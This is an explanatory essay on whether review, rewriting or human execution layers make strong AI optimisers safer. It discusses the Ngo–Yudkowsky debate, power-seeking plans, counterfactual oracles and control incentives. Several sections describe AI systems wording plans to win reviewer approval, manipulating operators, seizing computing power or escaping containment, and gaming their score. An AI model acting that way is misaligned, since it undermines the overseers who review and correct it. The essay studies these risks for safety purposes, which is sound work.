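# Intermediate processing between AI optimisers and their effects on the world

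## What does it mean to place processing between an AI optimiser and the world?

An AI optimiser is a computer system that searches over possible outputs and picks those that score high on some objective. For example, a phone's route planner compares paths through a road network and returns the one with the shortest predicted travel time. People who work on AI safety worry about much stronger optimisers, which might search over factory designs, computer programs or business strategies and pick among them by what each would do to the world.

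Many attempts to make an AI optimiser safe focus on the system itself, for example on its objective or its training. Other proposals add a layer, which is anything between the optimiser's output and its effects that can block, change, narrow or carry out that output. An engineer who reads a plan before anyone builds from it is a layer, and so is a program that tests code before it runs. Ordinary AI products contain many layers. Researchers disagree about how much a layer would help if the optimiser were far more capable than the people or programs doing the checking.

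### The chain from output to effect

An output is whatever the optimiser produces, such as a paragraph of text, a blueprint or a command to a motor. An effect is any change in the world that results from the output, whether or not anyone wanted it or the objective accounts for it. The optimiser picks an output x, the processing layer turns x into y, and y changes the world. If L is the layer and W is the world's response, then y = L(x) and the result is W(L(x)). With no layer, y = x. A layer that blocks an output puts nothing in its place, and the world continues as it would have without the output.

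An AI's output can look very different from its effects. In *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong about using an AI to build a fusion power plant, one participant imagined an AI planning maintenance on the reactor. The fastest procedure involves breaking open the vacuum chamber, which fires a small nut out of the window at the speed of a bullet. The written plan contains only an instruction to open a certain valve. That instruction is the output, and a person reading it would have trouble predicting the flying nut, which is one of its effects.

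The worry about strong optimisers is mostly about future-directed optimisation, which means choosing an output x for its predicted effects on later states of the world. The system uses a model to predict what would follow from each candidate x, scores each predicted future, and returns the x with the best score. Many AI systems choose their outputs in other ways. For example, a program that completes sentences may pick the most likely next word regardless of what the reader will do after reading it. Elsewhere in the fusion-plant thread, a participant described robots that learn mainly by copying human movements, with a little reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) added to make them succeed more often. The participant who had been raising objections granted that imitation brings a fair amount of safety, but expected such a system to be only about as smart as the people it copies.

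One system can choose in both ways. Large language models first learn to predict human text, and developers then train many of them further on rewards for finishing tasks. The arguments about optimisers therefore apply more to a system the more its behaviour comes from search over consequences. "Optimiser" is best read as a description of what a system does on a particular task, and it may not fit the same system on every task.

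### Why strong search over futures is risky

The first reason is flawed objectives. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Optimisers have the same problem because they search for whatever scores well, which can include exploiting errors in the scoring. In an example from the fusion-plant thread, someone asks an AI to move a box from one place to another, and the AI detonates a nearby explosive. The blast scatters everything in the laboratory, and most of what remains of the box lands in the right place. The stated task did not mention keeping the box in one piece.

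A small calculation shows why more search makes this worse. Suppose the objective scores each candidate plan at its true value plus some error, and that value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one. If the optimiser picks the best-scoring of ten plans, the winner scores about 2.2 on average, and its true value is about 1.1. With a million plans, the winner scores about 6.9 and its true value is about 3.4. Longer search still finds better plans here, but their scores exceed their true values by a growing amount. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, nearly all of the winner's score after a long enough search comes from error, and its true value may be no better than that of a plan picked at random. Which case applies depends on the objective, and designers often don't know in advance how its errors are distributed.

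The second reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. Having more money, computing power and control over one's surroundings helps with nearly any goal, as does not being switched off before finishing. A system with the goal of building a fusion plant and a system with the goal of curing a disease would both score higher, other things equal, in futures where they had more resources and fewer people could interfere, even if neither valued power for its own sake. High-scoring plans tend to include these steps, so a search thorough enough to find the best plans may find them. In the fusion case, the easiest route to a reactor might involve building self-replicating machines, some of which escape, or writing a second AI that gets loose.

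The strength of this tendency depends on what the system can choose among and how far into the future its objective extends. A chess program plays very well but never tries to buy a faster processor, because it can only output chess moves and its objective ends with the game. An optimiser that has a budget and an internet connection and plans construction over several years has many more ways to gain from extra resources.

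The two reasons conflict over how to divide up work. If people break a project into many small tasks and score each one separately, they risk an exploding-box failure at every step, because no single score covers the condition in which the box arrives. If they score only the final result, whether the reactor produces fusion, the AI has good reason to keep the laboratory intact. But it now searches over long plans with a wide choice of means, which is where instrumental convergence mostly arises. The critic in the fusion-plant thread said that long-range optimisation brings fewer stupid industrial accidents "and more deep AI problems".

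### What a layer can do to an output

A layer can do four kinds of thing to x before it reaches the world.

The processing can block some of the optimiser's outputs x and let the rest through unaltered. Many chatbot services use a second program to check each answer and withhold it if it appears to contain, for instance, instructions for making a weapon. A coding assistant that waits for the user's permission before running a command also has a blocking layer, in which the user decides what passes.

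The processing can rewrite x, so that y differs from it. The difference may be only a few characters, as when a company uses a language model to answer customers and passes each draft through software that removes phone numbers and account details. It may also be large, as when an engineer redraws an AI's rough design.

The processing can restrict the form of the optimiser's output, x. A spam filter may contain a large neural network, but the mail program around it accepts only two answers, spam or not spam. Nobody has to judge whether a particular answer is dangerous, because the designers have already limited how much information any answer can carry.

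The processing can also carry x out. When a user asks an AI assistant to book a table, the language model typically produces a short piece of text naming a tool and some details, and an ordinary program makes the booking. A participant in the fusion-plant thread wanted the same arrangement for buying parts. The main AI could not place orders itself. It would pass requests to an isolated, tested system with human-written components and an automatic review, because money is involved. People can also carry x out, though there is disagreement about whether this makes a dangerous plan any safer.

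Real layers often combine several of these. The purchasing system accepts orders only in a set form, can refuse them, and places the ones it accepts. The four are still worth distinguishing because they protect against different things.

### The fusion-plant proposal

The proposal that opened the fusion-plant thread was about bounding the optimiser's task. It assumes that someone already has a model of the world divided neatly into variables, each tied to a place and standing for something people care about. Its proposer admits that this is a large assumption. The designer then picks a region of that model surrounded by a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables such that anyone who knows their state learns nothing more about the inside by looking further out. The region has to contain some actuators, the motors and other devices through which the AI can act.

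Next the designer writes the goal as a small program that would fit inside the region. For a fusion plant, the program takes in water and gives out helium and electricity. The designer replaces the region's real contents in the model with this program, a kind of surgery on cause-and-effect models associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The altered model describes what would happen if a perfect fusion plant sat in the region. The AI then searches for the actions a that bring B(a), the behaviour the original model predicts for the region after those actions, as close as possible to B*, the region's behaviour in the altered model.

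Some of the objections were about things the goal leaves out, such as radiation and toxic chemicals. A more general objection was that a sufficiently capable AI would build a better world model than the one its designers gave it, improve itself, and find a flaw in the set-up to exploit. The designers could add limits to prevent this, but these would also reduce how much the AI could do in the world.

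Another reply asked whether the proposal was an approach to alignment at all, meaning the problem of getting an AI to do good things and not bad ones. A commenter answered that it is "definitely possible to build AI safely" under several conditions. The AI must be restricted in time and space. Its plans must be "never directly used as they were modeled to be used" but go through processing steps that involve human and AI oversight. And nobody must use it on problems so broad that oversight becomes difficult. The commenter did not count this as alignment proper, because people have strong incentives to use AI in the ways these conditions rule out, for instance on tasks that move faster than humans can supervise.

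Processing is only one of several conditions in the claim, and the commenter did not argue that it would be enough on its own.

### Two claims in one sentence

The condition about processing runs together two different ways in which a layer might reduce risk.

One purpose of the layer is to catch bad plans. The overseers look at the AI's output x, recognise that it would do harm, and stop or repair it. This depends on how well the overseers can judge and whether they think of the right question. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, another LessWrong post, describes a person who builds a generator from an AI's design without ever asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. It concludes that designers have to ask at least some of the right questions in advance, which is still a lot better than every user having to ask them every time. Designers could build such questions into a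 layer. A fixed check for weapons potential, for example, would run whether or not the user thought of it, but it would not help with a danger the designers had also missed. The critic of the fusion-plant proposal argued that doing a task yourself requires finding one sane plan, whereas making an AI's plans safe by checking them requires ruling out every insane one.

The other claim is that the layer breaks the link between what the optimiser predicted and what happens. The optimiser chose x because W(x), the future in which its plan goes ahead exactly as written, scored best. If the actual future is W(L(x)) instead, a plan that depended on a long and precise series of events may fail. For example, an AI's plan to repair a machine might rely, in a way no reader would notice, on the exact order and timing of forty steps to produce some side effect. An engineer who takes the general idea and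 does the repair in the usual way will probably not produce the side effect, even if they never spotted it.

Either of these can hold without the other. A layer that only blocks may catch many bad plans, but every plan it approves goes ahead as the optimiser modelled it, so the link stays intact for those plans. If the reviewer approves the valve instruction in the maintenance plan, the nut still flies off. A layer that rewrites plans, or carries them out in its own way, can break the link even if its operators don't know which plans were bad. Restricting the form of the output doesn't necessarily do either. It leaves fewer harmful outputs to choose from, but an optimiser that picks "yes" over "no" may have correctly predicted the result of "yes".

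Breaking the link does not always improve safety, because a safe plan may depend on its details too. Someone who leaves out a cooling step because it looks redundant also breaks the link, and may make a safe plan dangerous. Other outputs are dangerous in almost any form. If x is a design for a machine that copies itself, the machine may still do so after moderate changes to the drawings.

The second claim also assumes that the optimiser's predictions leave out the layer. An optimiser that models the engineer as well as the machine can search for the x with the best W(L(x)), and its plan then takes the engineer's habits into account like any other part of the world. The claim therefore depends on whether the optimiser scores plans as executed, meaning as if someone carried them out exactly as written, or as delivered, meaning with the layer's reaction included.

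## Is a dangerous plan safer if people carry it out?

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a text chat about an AI that writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares moderated the chat. Yudkowsky has asked readers not to present what he wrote there as his main argument about AI risk, because he was answering Ngo's questions and would have answered someone else differently.

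Yudkowsky expects that once a few groups can build AI powerful enough to destroy the world, one of them will have to use its AI to prevent that. His usual example is building self-replicating molecular machines that melt the world's graphics processors, though he says he doesn't intend this. Ngo was asking about the first systems that can plan and do research better than people, which might be much weaker than the AI Yudkowsky has in mind.

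### A planner that only writes

1. Ngo proposed a system that makes much better plans than any human but doesn't act on them: "it just writes them down for humans to look at". He compared it to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. The visual cortex settles which objects are in view without pursuing a goal, so perhaps a planner could settle which plans to print in the same way.

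2. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose the plans that people see. If it picks them for their predicted consequences, it is doing future-directed optimisation whether or not it controls any machinery. He compared two ways of using an AI that designs molecular machines. In one, the AI sends strings of DNA code straight to a laboratory that makes proteins from them. In the other, people read the strings and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety, since the people are just one more physical system between the AI and the proteins.

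3. Yudkowsky also offered a way to picture a strong optimiser without imagining a mind. Suppose a malfunctioning time machine spits out whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. It has no desires and does no reasoning. Its outputs may still kill the people who run it, because if their deaths would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world and not about the machine's character. The idea came from a story he had written about time travel in which history has to be consistent. The loop in the story kills the builders of the time machine, who would otherwise have closed it. He concluded that the danger lies in the search being strong and effective, however it works inside.

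4. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky was worried about feedback. If people train a planner by rating its plans, it may learn to write plans that get high ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a search over futures too, aimed at the moment when someone presses "approve". But he thought the problem would remain even if training worked perfectly. The system would still print plans that steer the world to a high-scoring outcome when people follow them, and he compared asking for a planner that doesn't do this to asking for "nonwet water".

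The DNA comparison is convincing for people who copy without understanding, because they leave the output unchanged and only add a delay. It doesn't cover an engineer who understands the design and can refuse it, or build something different from the same idea. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could understand plans as powerful as the ones he has in mind. In November 2021 he went back over the debate with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had drafted a summary of it. Yudkowsky described a design for molecular machinery as megabytes of instructions for how small manipulators should place trillions of atoms, and said no human could check what all those instructions were for.

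The time machine is a worse match for a planner because it picks outputs by their actual consequences, including the reactions of everyone who reads or handles them. A planner picks outputs by the consequences its model predicts, and the model may leave out the reader. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that the time machine is stronger, because it could in effect buy the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, which a superintelligence couldn't do without rigging the draw. The example shows that an output can be dangerous even when nothing behind it wants anything, but not that every strong planner takes its readers into account.

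### Planning for situations that are not real

Ngo's next proposal was a planner with no stake in its own situation.

5. Ngo imagined a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that leads from one to the other. Someone then gives it a situation that nobody is in. The plan would work if that situation were real, but the system isn't using the plan to get anything in the world where it runs. Ngo thought this made it different from an agent that is trying to achieve goals in its actual situation. In his later summary, the planner reasons about consequences but doesn't choose what to say as a means to an end.

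6. Yudkowsky granted that such a system makes sense and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would reliably produce it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without producing creatures that explicitly aim at this, and a system trained on hypothetical problems might likewise end up with aims that go beyond them. A plan that would kill its readers in the imagined situation might also kill its readers in the real one. And if someone describes the real world to the planner as though it were hypothetical, the planner becomes the dangerous system without any change to its insides.

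7. Soares thought some readers would still see a difference. The hypothetical planner prints descriptions of plans that would work if someone executed them, while the frightening system executes its plans directly. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a difference, but said that the planner is only "one line of outer shell command" away from the frightening system. A shell command is a typed instruction that tells a computer to run a program, so he meant that somebody could connect the planner's output to the world with almost no work.

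8. Ngo then asked whether safety could be a matter of degree. Some of the effort behind a plan goes into solving the task, and some may go into manipulating whoever will carry it out. Perhaps training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on the reader, for instance by letting through only the broad outline of each plan. Yudkowsky replied that the AI wouldn't divide its work that way, because from the optimiser's side these are all just outputs with consequences. He also said that a system which designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. The share would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought.

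Describing the real world to the planner and connecting its output to machinery are separate changes. People will describe the real world to it as soon as they want to use it, because most of them need plans for the real world, but they can still decline to connect it to machinery. The two systems therefore do differ, but the difference is easy to remove and lasts only as long as everyone who has the planner chooses not to connect it.

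The planner may also keep scoring plans the same way when the situation becomes real. A planner that scores plans as if they will be carried out gains nothing from wording them to win the reader's acceptance. Yudkowsky's doubt that training would produce such a planner is therefore a more serious objection than the shell command.

Yudkowsky supported that doubt with analogies. Ngo had suggested comparing how much reward a system gets from learning about humans with how much it gets from becoming a better engineer. Yudkowsky answered that people developed nuclear power even though nuclear plants had never helped their ancestors survive. Selection for chipping flint tools and outwitting one another had produced general abilities that also covered nuclear engineering. He also said that a system trained to drive red cars very well will be able to drive blue cars. These analogies are about what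 a system can do, while Ngo's 99% was about how it spends its time. Yudkowsky accepted that a system might never drive a blue car, but thought it dangerous to have the ability so close at hand. Asked in effect whether an AI could be superhuman at molecular engineering but not at manipulating people, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default", and said he didn't know how to build one.

### Plans that correct their own course

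People rarely follow instructions exactly, but Soares gave a reason to doubt that this makes a dangerous plan much safer. In notes he added to the transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, he imagined a plan for founding a company that succeeds virtually every time someone tries it. Such a plan has to cover what to do when things go wrong. It might contain general methods for spotting competitors, along with superhumanly good ways to analyse their psychology and put pressure on their weak points. A plan like this still reaches its target when circumstances change, including when the people following it depart from it slightly. On this view, imprecise execution protects against harm that depends on accidental details of a plan, but does much less against a plan that is good at reaching a bad target.

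Soares added that people want such a plan to recover from every disturbance except their own decision to stop it or change its aim, which he considered a very unnatural thing to ask of a plan. He also suspected that Ngo accepted much of the argument but disagreed about whether anyone needs plans that strong. A plan full of gaps and mistakes, which people patch as they go, may be good enough for a lot of useful work.

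Shah similarly thought that separating planning from execution doesn't solve the problem but raises the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. A written plan can cause human extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. Shah saw a non-trivial chance that measures like this would be enough until AI could do what Yudkowsky thinks is needed. Yudkowsky replied that the separation is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for that is no more useful than a rock.

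Yudkowsky's dilemma holds only if there is nothing useful between an AI that does no more than a rock and one whose plans nobody can understand. Shah expects AI to improve gradually, with a period in which its plans are better than people's own but people can still see where they lead. Ngo didn't rely on people's good intentions. When Shah suggested in a draft that people would carry out world-saving plans but not world-destroying ones, Ngo disagreed, saying that plenty of people would be willing to do things with AI that could destroy the world.

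### Most plans that work seek power

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold tried to restate the dispute as a partly fictionalised dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In the dialogue, Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Because of instrumental convergence, most plans that might work involve acquiring resources. Most ways of acquiring resources on that scale are unfriendly to human values, because human values are complicated and a plan has to get all of them right, whereas seeking power is simple to specify.

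This claim is about the list and doesn't mention an agent. An oracle is an AI system whose only allowed action is to answer questions. If someone asks an oracle for a plan near the top of the list, the answer will probably be harmful even if the oracle is honest and wants nothing.

Arnold then imagines an optimistic researcher who promises to inspect the plans and not use the unfriendly ones. Arnold replies that the researcher may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and that even a researcher who can tell will have to read a great many plans before finding a good one. Wentworth agrees, and says people tend to picture an oracle producing 100 plans, of which perhaps half are reasonable.

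The chance that an accepted plan is harmful depends heavily on the share of proposed plans that are harmless. Suppose a reviewer accepts every harmless plan and mistakenly accepts one harmful plan in a hundred. If half of the plans are harmless, about 1% of the accepted plans are harmful. If only one plan in a thousand is harmless, about 91% of the accepted plans are harmful, even though the reviewer is just as careful.

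But the argument doesn't establish the share for any actual system, because Wentworth counts across all possible plans and no AI draws its plans evenly from that space. A language model trained on human writing mostly proposes things that people might propose, and most such plans for medical research don't involve seizing power. Arnold considers training the oracle to print only plans that seem reasonable, but he doesn't find it obvious that this would help, since any remaining harmful plans would look reasonable.

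### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo replied to the dialogue with a test. Take Arnold's post and replace every mention of curing cancer with another task, in nine versions:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a Shakespeare-level poem
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
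- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

The reasoning is the same in every version, so if it is valid, it should hold for chess. It clearly doesn't, since chess programs beat grandmasters without becoming dangerous. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem too, and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. Some difference between playing chess and taking over the galaxy must therefore matter, and Arnold's post doesn't identify it or show whether the reasoning holds for curing cancer.

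In the replies to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, several people tried to draw the line between safe and dangerous tasks. One proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and building a billion-dollar company is hard and involves a great deal of contact with the world. Another argued that a company making a real product against strong competition must outwit its competitors, and that it isn't a big step from there to outwitting humans in general. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither gives a threshold. A third commenter asked why danger shouldn't begin at tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky.

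Others defended the argument even for chess. An oracle searching for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might advise its user to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would take this as a hint that his opponent knows about an affair, and lose on purpose. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system, one more inclined to pursue goals across the world, might do better at almost any task. He asked whether the first AI that can do a given task has to be agentic. Humans evolved to be good at gaining power and are poor at abstract thought by comparison, which is why they took over the world without yet proving the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo hoped that AI systems would master these tasks in a different order.

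### What the Riemann hypothesis shows about the test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

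In an announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous case. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", supplying steps that left him in awe. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) couldn't say how much of the result came from Alpöge's skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but supposed it was some of both.

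The result favours Ngo on version C. AI systems have solved the Riemann hypothesis and people have the proof, yet no AI seized power before or while finding it. Humans, by contrast, took over the world first. If Arnold's argument applied to every sufficiently hard task, this one should have been a candidate. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035, according to a reaction by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

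The proof counts for less against Yudkowsky, because he had made an exception for mathematics. In the 2021 chat he told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem could save the world, building an AI to find it would be a plausible approach, and easier than the alternatives. He was picturing a shallow system that memorises huge numbers of patterns and searches deeply. Claude, by contrast, is a general-purpose model that also writes prose and software. Anthropic reported that in an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, which failed but produced a partial result, Claude volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. So the proof isn't evidence that a narrow, unagentic system could have produced it. The absence of a catastrophe also doesn't show what such a system would do with more power or a better opportunity. In 2026 Yudkowsky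 responded that the methods should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

We can learn almost nothing about the remaining versions from this result, because people don't have to carry out a proof or even understand it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide by the mathematician Rubinstein (2026), still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. People can trust the result anyway, because a program can verify that a proof is valid. But no program can verify in advance that a plan for a cancer treatment or a company will do only what its users want, because the treatment has to work in patients and the company has to deal with competitors.

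### Harm before there is a plan

All these arguments are about what happens after an AI produces a plan. An AI asked to design molecular machines could do harm in two ways. It might return a booby trap that looks like the requested design but does something else when people build it. Or it might do harm while it is still working on the design, for example by breaking out of the computer system meant to contain it.

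A reviewer who could reliably tell a real design from a booby trap could reject the booby traps. But neither reviewing the plan nor refusing to carry it out would prevent harm during the planning, because that harm reaches the world without passing through the plan and may be done before anyone reads it.

Hard planning problems make this more likely. If a design needs new insights, the system probably has to manage its own research by choosing which articles to reread, setting intermediate goals and noticing when an approach is failing. This is harmless as long as the actions stay internal. But a system could pursue the subgoal of understanding the chemistry of boron either by rereading an article or by seizing more computing power. Developers have no method that guarantees a powerful system will always keep to harmless actions.

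The hypothetical planner has this problem too. Even if it scores finished plans only by how they would turn out in an imagined world, it runs on real computers, and more computing power would help it find plans that score better. Limiting what the system can reach while it runs addresses this problem and is a separate safeguard from having people carry out the plan.

### The premises each side needs

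Yudkowsky's conclusion that human execution adds almost no safety depends on three premises. The first, which his DNA example assumes, is that any plan strong enough to matter is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. The second is that the target of the search differs from what people want, since a strong plan for a good end is no threat. The third is that training will, by default, produce systems whose general abilities extend to manipulating people. He expects this of the methods developers will find first, but does not claim it of all possible minds.

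Ngo can accept that the danger lies in strong search and still think human execution helps, but only if several conditions hold. Some useful plans must be simple enough for people to follow, and training must produce a planner that optimises for the task and hardly at all for influencing its readers. The people who have the planner must not connect it directly to the world or carry out plans they know to be harmful. The planning itself must also do no damage before any plan is carried out, and human execution does nothing to ensure that.

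## When does an optimiser have a reason to influence the layer?

Ngo's case for having humans carry out an AI's plans depends on the planner not choosing plans for their effect on readers. Some people doubt that a strong planner could avoid this, since printing a plan is itself an action that affects the world. Others reply that a program could search a huge space of plans and judge each by what would happen if it were carried out, without working out what would happen when its answer appears on a screen.

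Suppose someone tests a new planner by asking for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. Step one is to convince the operator that paperclips are the best thing in the world, and the plan includes the argument to use. The operator reads this and never presses the button that would run the plan. Even if the AI predicts this refusal, the prediction changes its choice only if it scores plans by what happens after they are delivered, including the reader's reaction. If it scores them by what would happen if they were executed, the refusal doesn't affect the score. Sceptics who find the story unrealistic because they expect a competent AI to foresee the refusal and print something else are assuming the first kind of scoring.

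Scoring plans as executed removes the reason to hide manipulation from whoever reads the plan first. Plans may still include manipulation, since manipulating people may be the best way to get something done once the plan is under way.

### Two plans and one reviewer

Suppose a planner has found two plans. Plan A is worth 10 on the planner's objective if someone executes it, but a reviewer would approve it with probability 0.6. Plan B is worth 9, and it is worded to persuade, so the reviewer would approve it with probability 0.95. A rejected plan is worth nothing.

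| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Scored as executed | 10 | 9 |
| Scored as delivered | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 |

With the same plans, reviewer and objective, a planner prints A if it scores plans as executed and B if it scores them as delivered. With delivery scoring, a plan worth 6.5 would beat A if the reviewer approved it with probability 0.95, so the planner would give up about a third of its plan's value to get it approved.

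The score as delivered also doesn't depend on how a plan wins approval. Plan B might have clearer diagrams than A, which would help everyone, or it might leave out a hazard that A mentions. A warning about the hazard doesn't lower the planner's score under execution scoring, but under delivery scoring it does whenever it makes approval less likely.

A reviewer can favour persuasive plans even when the planner ignores its readers. If half of a planner's output happens to be persuasive, and the reviewer approves persuasive plans with probability 0.95 and other plans with probability 0.6, about 61% of the approved plans will be persuasive, a modest rise from 50%. A planner that scored plans as delivered could have a much larger effect, because it could search millions of wordings for the one this reviewer is least likely to refuse.

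### Which arrow has to be missing

A causal influence diagram shows which variables in a decision problem affect which others. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to compare proposals for safe AI. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the score the decision-maker is trying to raise, and a circle for any other variable. A solid arrow from X to Y means X affects Y. Dotted arrows into a square show what the decision-maker knows when it chooses.

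The diagrams help to locate control incentives. Let D be the optimiser's decision, U its score, and X some other variable. Let V be the highest expected score that the optimiser can reach by choosing D. Let V_X be the highest expected score it could reach if it could also set X, using whatever information X normally responds to. The optimiser has a control incentive over X if

V_X > V.

In the two-plan example, let X be the reviewer's verdict. A planner that scores plans as delivered can reach 8.55 by printing B. If it could also set the verdict, it would print A, approve it, and get 10. Because this score is higher, the planner has a control incentive over the verdict. A planner that scores plans as executed already gets 10 by printing A, so setting the verdict would not raise its score.

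If no chain of arrows leads from X to U, changing X can't change the score, so the optimiser has no control incentive over X. To act on an incentive, the optimiser also needs a chain of arrows from D to X. The worrying pattern is therefore a path from the decision, through the layer, to the score.

With a working layer, the output D affects the verdict L, which affects the state of the world W. If the score is based on real results, W then affects U. Designers could cut this path at any of its three arrows. However, the layer is useless if the reviewer decides without looking at the plan (no arrow from D to L) or if the verdict makes no difference to what happens (no arrow from L to W). The arrow to cut is therefore the one from W to U, which means the score has to stop depending on what actually happens after the review.

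Designers can do this by basing the score on W*, the state of an imagined world in which someone executes the plan exactly as written. In the diagram for scoring as executed, D affects W*, and W* affects U, but L has no effect on W*. The planner still gains from finding a better plan, but not from influencing the verdict.

A missing path rules out the incentive only if the diagram is accurate. Suppose the company running the planner gives more computing power to planners whose plans reviewers often approve, and more computing power leads to higher scores on later plans. The verdict then affects the score through a path the designers may have left out of the diagram. A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the reviewer approved every plan, V and V_X would both be 10 and there would be no control incentive, even though all the arrows were present.

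Everitt and colleagues applied the same reasoning to systems that answer questions. In ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers, the system's answer doesn't affect the correct one. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat, however the system labels it. But a system that forecasts share prices may affect those prices, because people trade on its forecasts. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and investors trust it enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt and the system gets full reward for an accurate forecast.

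### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle designed to have no reason to make such forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, for example by tricking the people who read it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answers would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also any reason to be accurate. The design avoids this problem by rewarding accuracy only on the rare occasions when nobody reads the answer.

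1. Someone asks for the value of F, a quantity that will become known later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives a forecast o.
2. With some small probability, an event E occurs, which they call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. People read the forecast only after that.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system records it, waits until F is known, and rewards the oracle for how close it came.

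The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the forecast equals the expected value of F. A common example is S = −(F − o)², a penalty equal to the squared error.

The best forecast follows in a few steps. Let p be the probability of an erasure and m the expected value of F given an erasure, written E(F | E). With the squared penalty, the oracle's expected reward is

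−p × [Var(F | E) + (m − o)²],

where Var(F | E) is the variance of F given an erasure, a measure of how unpredictable F is. The forecast can't change this variance or m, because nobody reads the forecast when there is an erasure. The only part that depends on the forecast is (m − o)², which is smallest when o = m. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. An answer that tricks people into releasing it earns nothing, since the trick can work only if they read it, and in that case the reward is zero whatever the answer says.

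This reasoning holds only if the oracle can't control whether an erasure happens. Under the squared penalty, the oracle usually gets a negative reward if there is an erasure and zero otherwise, so it would gain by preventing erasures if it could. The oracle also has to answer without knowing whether there will be an erasure. If it knew that people were going to read its answer, every possible answer would earn zero, and the reward would no longer favour an accurate answer over a harmful one.

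Everitt and colleagues' diagram of this design shows two copies of the world, one actual and one counterfactual. People read the answer only in the actual copy. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, so the optimiser has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people see it, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 0.7 times what it would otherwise have earned plus 0.6 times the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erasures. Its squared error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

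Take the company that would earn 6 if left alone. The trained oracle says 6. Once people read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for matching the published result would look for a forecast x that comes true after people read it:

x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so 0.4x = 4.2 and x = 10.5.

The company's prospects justify a forecast of 6, and the oracle's own influence accounts for the other 4.5.

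The drawback is that the forecasts people read are wrong. A perfectly trained counterfactual oracle underestimates every published result by 0.3 times the company's undisturbed profit, and its average squared error is about 19 if people ask about all 26 companies equally often. The experiment confirms that training on erasures produces the counterfactual answer. It provides less evidence about manipulation, because a network this small has no model of its readers and is incapable of deliberate deception.

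### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome it is about. Their theory of such forecasts, developed since about 2020, distinguishes a stable forecast from one that scores best. A forecast is stable if it is still accurate after people respond to it. For the company above, a forecast of 10.5 is stable.

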